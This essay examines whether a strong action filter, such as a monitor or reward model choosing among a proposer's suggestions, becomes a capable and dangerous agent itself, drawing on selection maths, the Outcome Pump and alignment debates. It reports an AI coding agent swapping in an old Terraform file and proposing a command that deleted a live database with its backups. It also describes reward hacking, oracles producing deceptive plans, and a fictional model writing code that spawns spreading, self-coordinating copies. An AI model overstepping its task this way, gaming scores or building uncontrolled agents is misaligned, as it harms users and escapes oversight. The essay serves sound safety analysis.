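# Is a Sufficiently Strong Action Filter Itself a Capable and Dangerous Agent?

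## What is an action filter, and what is being asked about it?

An action filter is a component of an AI system that accepts, rejects or ranks the actions that another component proposes. Developers use filters to block harmful commands from AI systems that operate computers, and to pick the best of several candidate outputs. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have hoped to go further by letting an untrusted system only make suggestions and having a filter decide which to carry out. Critics reply that a filter able to find safe and useful actions among poor suggestions must understand how actions lead to results, which would make the filter itself dangerous.

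Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server. One program, the proposer, suggests steps: back up the data, copy the tables, compare the row counts, point the website at the new server, delete the old copy. A second program, the filter, accepts or rejects each step, and only accepted steps run. The proposer might be a capable language model or something much cruder, even a program that picks commands at random. The cruder the proposer is, the more the success of the move depends on the filter.

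### Monitors, reward models and sampling

A monitor is a filter that watches a running AI system and flags or blocks its actions. A reward model is a model trained to score outputs by how well they match what people want. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes how developers use reward models throughout the later training of language models, both to choose training data and to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The same reward model can therefore help train a proposer and later filter its outputs.

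Systems commonly combine a proposer with a filter in one of two ways. In rejection sampling, the proposer keeps producing candidates until the filter accepts one. If one candidate in ten is acceptable and the filter makes no mistakes, this takes ten draws on average. (In language-model training, the term often refers more narrowly to sampling many answers, ranking them with a reward model and training further on the best. *RewardBench 2* uses it this way.) In best-of-n, the proposer produces a fixed number n of candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as using the reward model to rerank outputs, with no extra training of the proposer.

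Best-of-n can make a mediocre proposer succeed much more often. If each candidate is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a proposer that is right 30% of the time succeeds 97% of the time with ten draws, and one that is right 10% of the time succeeds 99.5% of the time with fifty. Both figures assume a filter that always recognises a correct answer.

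*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n sampling can only return outputs that the proposer produced. The chance of finding a rare output therefore depends on how often the proposer produces it and on the number of draws, whether it is a good plan or a bad plan that happens to score well. Reward hacking means scoring well with a filter or reward model without doing what it should measure. Selection pressure is the push towards whatever the filter accepts, whether from repeated sampling, a search or a training run.

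### Blocking harm and finding what is useful

A veto filter blocks the few actions it judges harmful and allows the rest. A selecting filter picks out the few actions that are both safe and useful. Because both return a yes or a no, it is easy to assume that one has the other's strengths.

The simplest veto filter is a one-line program that rejects every step. It prevents any loss of customer data, but it also prevents the database from being moved. Safety alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the claim that a filter "reliably picks safe, useful actions" is much stronger than the claim that it blocks harmful ones.

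Suppose a crude proposer suggests 1,000 steps, of which 50 would damage something, 940 are harmless but pointless (listing the same tables again, making an empty folder) and 10 would move the migration forward. A perfect veto filter removes the 50 and leaves 950, so only 1 in 95 of the steps it accepts is useful. A perfect selecting filter leaves only the 10, so it has to distinguish helpful steps from harmless ones. Which steps help depends on what the system has already copied and what the website needs to keep running.

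A good proposer almost closes the gap. If nearly every suggestion comes from a model that already knows how to run a migration, the suggestions are useful before any filtering, and a veto is enough. Monitors in commercial use mostly work this way. One example is the classifier in Claude Code, a tool that lets a language model write and run code for a user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a trade-off between needless blocks and missed violations. A fast, cautious first check needlessly blocked 8.5% of the actions in ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of a small set of real cases in which the model had overstepped its instructions. Adding a slower second check on the actions flagged by the first cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The program that rejects everything is the extreme case, since it misses no violations but blocks every acceptable action.

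A filter's false-positive rate is the share of bad candidates that it accepts, which here means the 17%. Anthropic instead uses the phrase for harmless actions that the classifier blocks. For a veto filter, only harmful actions count as bad candidates, but for a selecting filter, useless ones do too.

### Whole plans and single steps

Filters also differ in when they evaluate a plan. A whole-plan filter evaluates only finished plans, so it would pass or fail the entire migration, from backup to deletion, as a unit. A step filter evaluates a plan one step at a time, while the plan is still incomplete.

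Reward models differ in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* contrasts models that score complete solutions with models that score each reasoning step. It also describes a form of best-of-n that keeps the solution whose weakest step scores highest. The selection still happens only after all the candidates are complete, whereas a full step filter intervenes before the proposer builds on a bad step.

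According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Most single commands are routine and should be approved, and Anthropic thinks that many users approve them by reflex, so the gap does not show that plans are easier to judge.

A single step can also be hard to judge on its merits. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes a case from February 2026. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers according to a file listing the ones that exist. He had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of his existing set-up. While the AI agent was deleting the duplicates, it swapped in the old file, which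 also listed the live database of an online course platform. The agent then proposed to finish the clean-up with one command that deletes everything on the list. Grigorev was in effect the filter, and he let the command run because it looked logical to him. It deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later.

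With the newer file in place, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. Its wording is identical in the harmless and disastrous cases, so a filter that judges steps has to track what earlier steps changed. A selecting step filter also has to tell whether a half-finished plan can still end well.

The two distinctions are independent of each other, which gives four kinds of filter:

| | Whole-plan filter | Step filter |
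|---|---|---|
| **Veto filter** | Rejects a migration plan that deletes the old server before anyone has checked the copy | Blocks the deletion command when it comes up too early |
| **Selecting filter** | Finds, among many complete plans, one that moves the database intact | Picks, at each point, a command that brings the migration closer to completion |

### An old suspicion

The idea that a good enough filter would make the rest of the system unnecessary goes back at least to early online discussions of AI safety. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considered an AI with a human overseer who could blow it up at the first sign of defection. The AI would have a reason to disarm the overseer, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosives. A forum post about the same proposal, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, described a "filter" that rewrites the AI's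 utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that guides its choices. One commenter objected that anyone who could calculate the utility of outcomes in a separate module would not need an AI. They could "build an Oracle, give it your possible actions as input" and take the action with the highest score. Someone replied that this sounded like "an intelligent machine which has been crippled", since it would have to act through a human body.

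Armstrong's filter edits preferences rather than judging actions, but the exchange also applies to filters that judge actions. Whether the scores attach to outcomes or to actions also matters little. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues that a score for actions seems no harder to define than a score for whole possible worlds, and is just as usable for making decisions.

The commenter took the list of possible actions for granted, which is a large assumption. In chess the list is short, with twenty legal opening moves. But no machine could go through every possible sequence of computer commands for a database migration. Something has to narrow the list, and doing that may require a good part of the skill.

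### Three questions in one

Whether a strong filter is capable, whether it is dangerous, and whether it is an agent are three separate questions, and their answers can differ for a given filter.

One question is whether the filter has planning competence, the ability to tell which actions lead to a given outcome, with or without wanting that outcome. A filter that allows deletion of an old database only once the new copy is complete shows some planning competence, while a fixed rule against deleting anything shows none.

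Another question is whether the filter has goals, meaning that it tends to choose its outputs for their effects on the world. A filter without goals can work out that a step would lose data and reject it only because it was trained to reject such steps. A filter with goals might reject good steps until frustrated engineers gave it wider permissions. An older proposal for "tool" AI, which Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is based on the idea that a system can be competent without having goals. The tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then reports the answer instead of acting on it. Its defenders say that it has no overarching "want", and so gives no reason to expect deliberate trickery. However, an agent with the same objective would make the same calculation.

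Filters also differ in influence, meaning how much their verdicts can change. A filter that sees one suggestion at a time from a competent proposer can delay the migration or let a harmful step through, but it cannot write a step of its own. A filter that chooses among ten thousand varied suggestions at every step has much more control over the outcome. A reward model has even more influence when developers train the proposer on its scores, because training builds the reward model's errors into the proposer.

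### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on filters usually appears in fragments, spread over forum threads and dialogues. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A weak proposer supplies little of what makes a plan good.
2. The proposer and the filter together act well, in that what they do is reliably safe and useful.
3. So the competence lies in the filter.
4. A competent system may be dangerous.
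5. So the filter is no safer than the agent it replaces.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to accept separately but harder to accept together. If good plans are rare enough among the proposer's suggestions, most of the plans that even a very accurate filter passes will be bad, so we first need to establish how good a filter of whole plans must be when the proposer is weak. Reward hacking raises a different problem for premise 2, because a proposer and filter that together score well under heavy selection pressure may not be acting well.

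The step to 3 has some intuitive support. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised dialogue about why alignment is hard, says that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans". *Where do you get your capabilities from?* makes a related point about training on human feedback. When people rate a model's actions directly, training draws on their own ability to decide what a computer should do. When some other process works out the consequences, the raters only set the target. On this view, the competence belongs to whoever or whatever works out the consequences, which in the database case may well be the filter.

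But it can also come from elsewhere. A proposer that picks at random from a menu of standard database commands benefits from the work of the engineers who designed the menu, while one that types random characters has no such help. A large number of draws can also make up for some lack of skill. The inference to 3 therefore depends on when judging single steps amounts to planning, and on whether a filter must be as capable as the system it filters or only needs to be able to check actions, which is easier.

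Premise 4 is stated only as a possibility, and two questions bear on it. The first is whether selection alone can produce a dangerous plan without a planner, as in the Outcome Pump thought experiment, where a machine resets time until a stated outcome occurs. The second is whether a filter that can plan also has goals.

The conclusion in 5 is much stronger than 4, because a filter could know everything the agent knows and still be safer if it has no aims of its own or its verdicts can do little damage. Whether developers can treat a monitor as a low-risk component therefore depends on its goals and influence as well as its knowledge.

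## Can selection alone produce a dangerous plan?

### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, to show how a process with no mind could grant a wish disastrously. The machine consists of sensors, a tiny time machine and a rule that sets the probability of a reset after each possible outcome. If it always resets unless a coin lands heads, anyone who flips the coin sees heads. Chance acts as the proposer, and the pump filters whole futures by rejection sampling.

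The rule can also favour some outcomes over others by degrees. The probability that an outcome is the one that finally happens depends on how likely it was to begin with and how often it escapes a reset:

final probability ∝ original probability × (1 − reset probability)

Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin with a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails. Heads avoids a reset 1 time in 100 and tails 99 times in 100, so the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In another example, a machine spits out money. The user sets the reset probability at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. By continuing this pattern for larger sums, the user can favour the highest payout without knowing what it is. However, if the requested outcome is too improbable, the time machine breaks down first.

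In the main story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he uses a photo and pattern-matching software to identify her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air and far from the centre, which satisfies the condition he set.

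The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of almost 1, so the button should rule out results he would hate. But as he reaches for it, a flaming beam crushes him before he can press it. The button works as a veto filter, but it selects for futures in which nobody presses it, including those in which the user is dead.

Adding conditions to the wish does not help much. Yudkowsky supposes that the user forbids futures in which the building's materials are spread over too large a volume, and the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares about burns, trauma, the family dog and the lives of rescuers, and would trade some of these against others. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they already have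 a rule against it. Writing down every such judgement in advance would turn the wish into an enormous table covering every path events could take. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which is roughly how long a full description of them would have to be. That complexity affects how hard it is to make an AI want the right things, not what an AI could predict or understand. A language model can explain why an explosion is a bad way to rescue someone, so a filter built from one starts with far more of the description than the pump had. This does not settle whether the filter's verdicts would hold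 up under strong selection pressure.

The pump also differs from any real filter because it rejects a future only after that future has played out, so the only skill it needs is measuring a distance. A filter that checks a command before it runs has to predict the result. The pump is therefore evidence against the idea that when a mindless proposer and a filter together get results, the competence must be in the filter. The pump gets its results from an enormous number of attempts that use up no resources, each played out in the world.

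### Which futures were likely anyway

Yudkowsky says that "no wish is safe" with the pump, but several commenters on the essay think this goes too far. People get rescued from burning buildings much more often than explosions throw them out. A filter changes the odds of different futures, but the result still depends on how likely each future was beforehand.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that without the pump someone would bring the mother out in 1 future in 10, and an explosion would throw her clear in 1 in a million. One commenter proposed a rule that accepts every future in which she is more than 100 metres from the building after twenty minutes, and resets the others 99.9% of the time. Under this rule, the pump gets her out about 99% of the time. Rescue and explosion both satisfy the rule, so each becomes about ten times as likely, and rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as explosion.

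With a deadline of five seconds, no ordinary rescue is fast enough. Only freak events can meet the condition, and an explosion may be the most likely of them. Yudkowsky's own rule, which favours greater distances without limit, can go wrong in a similar way. On the numbers above, explosion becomes a more likely outcome than rescue once its chance of escaping a reset is more than 100,000 times that of rescue. The commenter concluded that only wishes for very improbable things are unsafe.

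The same commenter thought the essay suffered from being written before quantilizers were proposed. A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the actions an ordinary source would produce, instead of taking the single best. An action is therefore at most 100 times as likely to come from the quantilizer as from the source. If the source produces a catastrophic action once in a billion times, the quantilizer picks it at most once in ten million.

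Others replied that the pump draws from physical chance over the next few minutes, not from anyone's ordinary expectations. By then, whether the fire brigade will arrive in time may be practically settled. If so, the only futures still open are strange ones, in which tiny random disturbances set off a chain reaction in the gas, corrupt the pump's sensors or change a firefighter's mind. The commenters disagreed about which of these needed the smallest disturbance. One suggested that the fault would then lie with a machine that samples from such a bizarre source, not with the wish. Another answered that many possible sources are bizarre in this way, including physics.

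In practice, the safety of a filter depends heavily on its proposer. A language model trained on the work of human engineers mostly suggests things that engineers do, so the suggestions that pass a mild filter are mostly of that kind too. This is a problem for pairing a strong filter with a weak proposer, because the weaker the proposer, the harder the filter must select, and the less protection comes from the proposer's original odds of suggesting each plan.

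### The space of plans

The dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies the argument about futures to plans. It recounts a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks the listener to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans would fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything, and most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values. Wentworth stresses that he has only listed plans, and no agent has chosen one or acted on it.

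He explains the unfriendliness by counting bits. Each extra bit that a plan must get right halves the share of plans that qualify. Reasoning from goals to actions takes few bits to specify, whereas human values take many. If respecting human values took 30 more bits, only about one in a billion of the effective plans would respect them.

The dialogue then considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Someone might ask it for a hundred plans for curing cancer, expect half to be reasonable, and intend to act as a whole-plan filter by discarding the hostile ones. The dialogue replies that this person may not be able to tell which plans are hostile, and may have to read a vast number before reaching a good one. Training the oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans might not help, because it could end up producing deceptive ones. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in "the actual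 raw difficulty of the search", but that people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

Applied to real systems, this argument has the same gap as the claim that no wish is safe. It treats every plan on a list as equally likely, but no proposer draws from such a list. A medical researcher's first hundred ideas for curing cancer include very few that involve seizing power, however many such plans exist in principle. Counting plans predicts what a system will propose only if finding a plan for a hard enough goal requires searching well beyond what ordinary sources suggest. That is plausible for some goals, but the dialogue does not show that it holds for curing cancer.

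A long comment under the dialogue adds a different reason to expect agents to turn up inside plans. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan for a hard project in advance. A plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result, including results that force scientists to rethink their theories. It is far shorter to write "do some science and digest the actual results", but that instruction needs a reasoner to carry it out. According to the commenter, an oracle given a hard problem can therefore return one of four things:

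- a report that it found no plan;
- a report that it ran out of time or memory;
- a plan that involves running a reasoner;
- a request for live observations, to which it will respond with one action at a time.

The first two are useless. The third requires the reasoner in the plan to be safe, and the fourth requires the oracle itself to be safe. The commenter allows that a huge amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without any of this.

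Other commenters tested the idea by asking whether a perfect chess book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated player. One thought Carlsen would crush a beginner who had a book written by God, because the beginner would still search less deeply and blunder more. Another pointed out that an author who could predict Carlsen perfectly would need only half a page to list the moves to play. So a fixed plan can replace a reasoner when events are predictable enough, and filtering finished plans is much easier in those cases.

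### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

In a published 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested that AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. Solving intellectual problems seemed less dangerous to him than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world", so it does not matter how the task is described if a powerful, unaligned system produces the output.

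Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind as searches for an input whose result scores highly, where one function predicts the result and another scores it. A proposer and a selecting filter fit this description well, with the filter performing both functions. Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could keep the useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones. He compared this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. Developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

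Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher summarising the debate for a newsletter, later discussed with Yudkowsky whether it helps to have an AI state plans and leave people to carry them out. Shah gave Yudkowsky's view as "it is the plan itself that is risky", even if no agent wanted the goal that the plan serves. Yudkowsky agreed that stating plans is no great improvement if they are powerful enough for people to save the world with them, and added that if they are too weak for that, the AI is practically useless. But he rejected the phrase about no agent wanting the goal as confused, and said he would ask people to discuss the matter without the word "agent".

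Shah was more optimistic. He argued that if people carry out the plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it leads. This raises the level of intelligence at which the system becomes dangerous, perhaps by enough for people to get what they need from it first. He also held that reasoning from goals to actions is frightening only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. His first point is a defence of human filters, and it depends on how well people can understand plans.

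*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a fictional language model that seems to lack everything that makes an agent dangerous. It has excellent intuition but no wants, no memory between runs, and no more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. When the user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs all the code.

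The user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, Veedrac writes, it might have crashed or placed a lot of annoying orders. But one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to fix that. Later copies could have spread to other computers, kept a shared record of their results and shut down the less organised branches. The outcome would be a powerful agent built from repeated calls to a model that never wanted anything. In Veedrac's view, the model proposes the program simply because it is good at finding answers that work, and "an agent merely actualizes this danger".

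Veedrac calls this largely the same intuition as Yudkowsky's essay, with one difference. The Outcome Pump searches for the best future while it runs, whereas the language model in the story does no search when it answers. The only search happened during training, which left the model with a general ability to produce good answers.

The story shows how a system could produce a dangerous agent without being one. It gives no reason to think this likely, because everything after the program starts depends on ten-second thinkers correcting each other's mistakes faster than the mistakes pile up. Filtering also succeeds in the ending that Veedrac presents as the true one, where the user reads a short program, sees that nothing limits what it might do, and declines to run it. Veedrac grants that this can make systems without agency look much safer. But that safety is fragile now that tools such as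 Claude Code routinely run code written by a model.

### Chess, cancer and the Riemann hypothesis

In a reply posted under the dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" in the plan-space argument with other goals: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The rest of the argument stays the same for each goal. Yet it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without gathering power, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore needs to explain why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous goals.

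Some commenters answered that even playing chess is dangerous when a system can consider more than chess moves. One imagined an oracle whose best plan for winning is to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises the oracle knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic, highly intelligent system would probably misbehave at almost any task, but thought we learn little from this. He wanted to know how agentic the first system capable of a given task would be. That system might be far better at science than at taking over the world, just as humans took over the world without having proved the Riemann hypothesis.

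Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it, while founding a billion-dollar company is both hard and entangled. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody had a precise answer. A more useful suggestion was that the safe tasks are the ones where people can easily check that the output stays within a harmless range, such as legal chess moves or steps in a proof.

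One item on Ngo's list, the Riemann hypothesis, has since had a real test. Posed in 1859, the hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It had long served as a parable in AI safety. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked for a proof turns the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed it the next day.

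Nobody has reported that Claude seized computers or manipulated anyone to produce the proof, so Ngo's guess about this item was right. The proof therefore refutes the simplest form of the plan-space argument, in which a hard enough goal naturally leads to a power-seeking plan. It is also stronger evidence than Yudkowsky had allowed for in 2021, when he told Ngo that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising many simple patterns and searching very deeply. The evidence is stronger because Claude is a general-purpose system rather than a narrow theorem prover.

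We can infer much less from the result about a plan to cure cancer. A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step and doesn't need to understand why the proof works or what anyone might do with it. No such checker exists for a plan to cure cancer, which would have to involve hospitals, money and patients. The theorem also states exactly what the mathematicians wanted, whereas in the story a gap between the request and the wish killed the mother. Claude didn't do the search alone, either. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude far outpaced him near the end.

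People who worry about AI drew opposite conclusions from the proof. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to anything that developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, notes that superhuman research arrived before broad real-world autonomy, and considers this order lucky because it leaves time to automate safety research. A commenter objected that this helps only if a robust solution to alignment exists for such research to find. Williams suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

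A line drawn at what developers can "definitely test", in Yudkowsky's phrase, fits the evidence better than one drawn at some level of difficulty. Where a reliable test exists, developers can select very hard and still get what they asked for. But most things that people want from a powerful AI have only rough tests, and the Outcome Pump goes wrong because it selects hard on a rough test.

### Danger without an agent

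Selection can produce a dangerous plan with no agent behind it, but only if the stated outcome differs from the wanted one, the selection is strong enough to make rare events common, and the proposer can produce the harmful result. Even the pump can only choose among futures that physics allows. The same mechanism is mostly harmless when the wanted result is fairly common and the filter accepts it readily.

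The filter in Yudkowsky's story is a distance sensor wired to a reset switch, not an agent. An engineer who inspected it would find no planning ability or hidden aims, yet the machine would still be lethal. A filter can therefore be dangerous without being capable, so the argument that a strong filter is itself a capable agent needs separate support. That support has to come from what a filter must know to judge actions when it cannot observe their outcomes first.

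## How good must a filter of whole plans be when the proposer is weak?

If a share p of a proposer's finished plans is good, the chance that n draws include a good one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which grows slowly when p is small. Suppose that one in a thousand of a weak proposer's plans would move the customer database safely. A hundred draws then give about a 10% chance of a good plan, a thousand give 63%, and about 3,000 give 95%. For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws, so a proposer that produces good plans a tenth as often needs ten times as many draws.

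### Counting selection in bits

Each bit of selection halves the share of plans that qualify, so finding a one-in-a-thousand plan takes about 10 bits.

Researchers also measure how far selection shifts the proposer's outputs, usually with the KL divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then average over the outputs that selection returns. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Many papers stated the divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. For 3,000 draws, the bound is about 7 nats, or 10 bits.

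Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, with a score that ranks 1 above 0. Extra draws only bring the chance of a 1 closer to certainty, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice. In the database example, a perfect filter that only returns yes or no shifts the outputs by 6.4 nats over 3,000 draws, if the system falls back on a random plan when it finds no good one.

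Best-of-n can make any single plan at most n times as likely as it was under the proposer, so each doubling of the draws adds at most one bit of selection. In Wentworth's argument about plans for curing cancer, respecting human values might take 30 extra bits. A filter would then need about three billion effective plans to have a 95% chance of seeing one that respected human values. Bits measure how rare the target is, not how much the filter understands, so even the distance sensor in the Outcome Pump could supply 30 bits given enough resets.

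### When the filter makes mistakes

So far the filter has recognised every good plan and accepted no bad ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a filter that makes both kinds of mistake. Let s be the chance that the filter accepts a random candidate, and a the chance that the candidate is good and the filter accepts it. If the system draws N independent candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones, it ends up with a good one with probability

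(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a/s, is the filter's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are good. The second is the chance that the filter accepts any candidate. Drawing more candidates pushes the second factor towards 1 but doesn't change the first, so the chance of success can never exceed a/s. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.

A filter that accepts 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of each, since 99% of the plans it accepted would be good. But if the weak proposer supplies 100,000 plans, of which 100 are good, the filter accepts 90 good plans and 999 bad ones, so its precision is about 8%. The system succeeds 5.5% of the time with 100 draws and 8.0% with 300, and more draws cannot raise its success rate above 8.3%.

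For 90% of the accepted plans to be good, the filter could accept only 10 of the 99,900 bad ones, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. In general, reaching 90% requires the filter to accept good plans about 9/p times as readily as bad ones. That ratio has to be about 9,000 here, but the filter in the example has a ratio of 90. If the proposer produces good plans a tenth as often, the required ratio is ten times higher.

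The table shows how quickly the requirement grows for a filter that accepts 90% of good plans.

| Share of plans that are good | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one good plan | Ceiling with a 1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 91% | 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.009% | 1 in 10 million |
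| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.000009% | 1 in 10 billion |

A filter must also become more accurate over time if the system collects discoveries. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a loop in which an AI generates candidates, a filter checks them, and the system retrains on whatever passes. The system finds easy discoveries early, so new ones become rarer among its candidates. The filter's false-positive rate must fall in proportion to keep the share of bad additions constant. If the rate stays fixed, bad candidates eventually enter the collection faster than good ones, which Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap. Retraining can make this worse, because admitting a bad candidate may make similar ones more common.

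### Obvious and plausible mistakes

A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 can be easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that for every good plan, the weak proposer produces 990 strings of gibberish and 9 plausible bad plans. Any sensible filter rejects all the gibberish, so it can accept about 1% of the plausible bad plans and still have an overall false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. How discerning the filter must be therefore depends on how many plausible bad plans the proposer produces for each good one, and even a very weak proposer may produce few.

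Some evidence suggests that weaker proposers make more obvious mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using its original tests as the filter and a larger set of tests as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. The pattern was less robust with learned filters. At a fixed cut-off, most of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two proposers, but the difference disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the cut-off for each proposer so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

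This helps a weak proposer only up to a point. The false-positive rate on HumanEval was about 20 times lower for the weakest model than for the strongest, but according to the table, it must fall by a factor of 1,000 each time good plans become 1,000 times rarer. A plan to move a database can also be plausible but wrong in many ways. For example, it might copy every table correctly but in a sequence that loses the orders customers place during the move.

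### Good answers among many candidates

A project at Google DeepMind shows what low precision looks like in practice. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website now lists. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on the 700 problems that the site still marked as open. The agent included a language-model filter that checked its answers, and 212 came back as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these:

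- 137 were fundamentally flawed;
- 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one;
- 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

Only 13 of the graded answers (6.5%) were what the mathematicians wanted. Of those, only 4 seemed to be new, and the other 9 were for problems that already had published solutions. The agent's proposer was strong by ordinary standards, but p measures its strength relative to the problems, and by that measure it was weak.

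A better check of the reasoning would not catch the 50 misread problems. The human experts' most laborious step was finding out whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. Feng and colleagues point out that formal proof checking helps with neither. Models have since become much better at mathematics, which raises p for problems like these, but the same arithmetic applies to problems that are hard for the newer models.

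In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the error rate among accepted answers changes with the number of attempts. They took mathematics problems on which an automatic filter rejected a model's first answer, and grouped them by which attempt the filter first accepted. Human experts then re-marked a random sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% of them wrong when the filter had accepted the second attempt, 35% when it had accepted the third or fourth, and 49% when it had accepted the fifth to eighth.

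This can happen even if the filter has not become worse at judging. When a problem takes many attempts, the model probably solves it rarely, so p is low and a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong. Rao and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with a fixed false-positive rate, that the share of wrong answers must rise in this way. A developer who keeps sampling answers to the hardest problems until one passes therefore collects the least trustworthy answers. Two language models that re-marked the same answers missed much of the problem, putting the error rate in the hardest group at 24% and 13%, against the experts' 49%.

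### Stricter filters and repeated checks

The obvious remedy for a low ceiling is a stricter filter. Most filters score each plan, and the developer sets the cut-off for passing. Suppose a higher cut-off accepts 9% of good plans and 1 in 100,000 bad ones. That gives the required ratio of 9,000, and precision rises to 90%. But the filter now accepts only about one plan in 10,000, so the system must draw about 10,000 plans on average to get one that passes.

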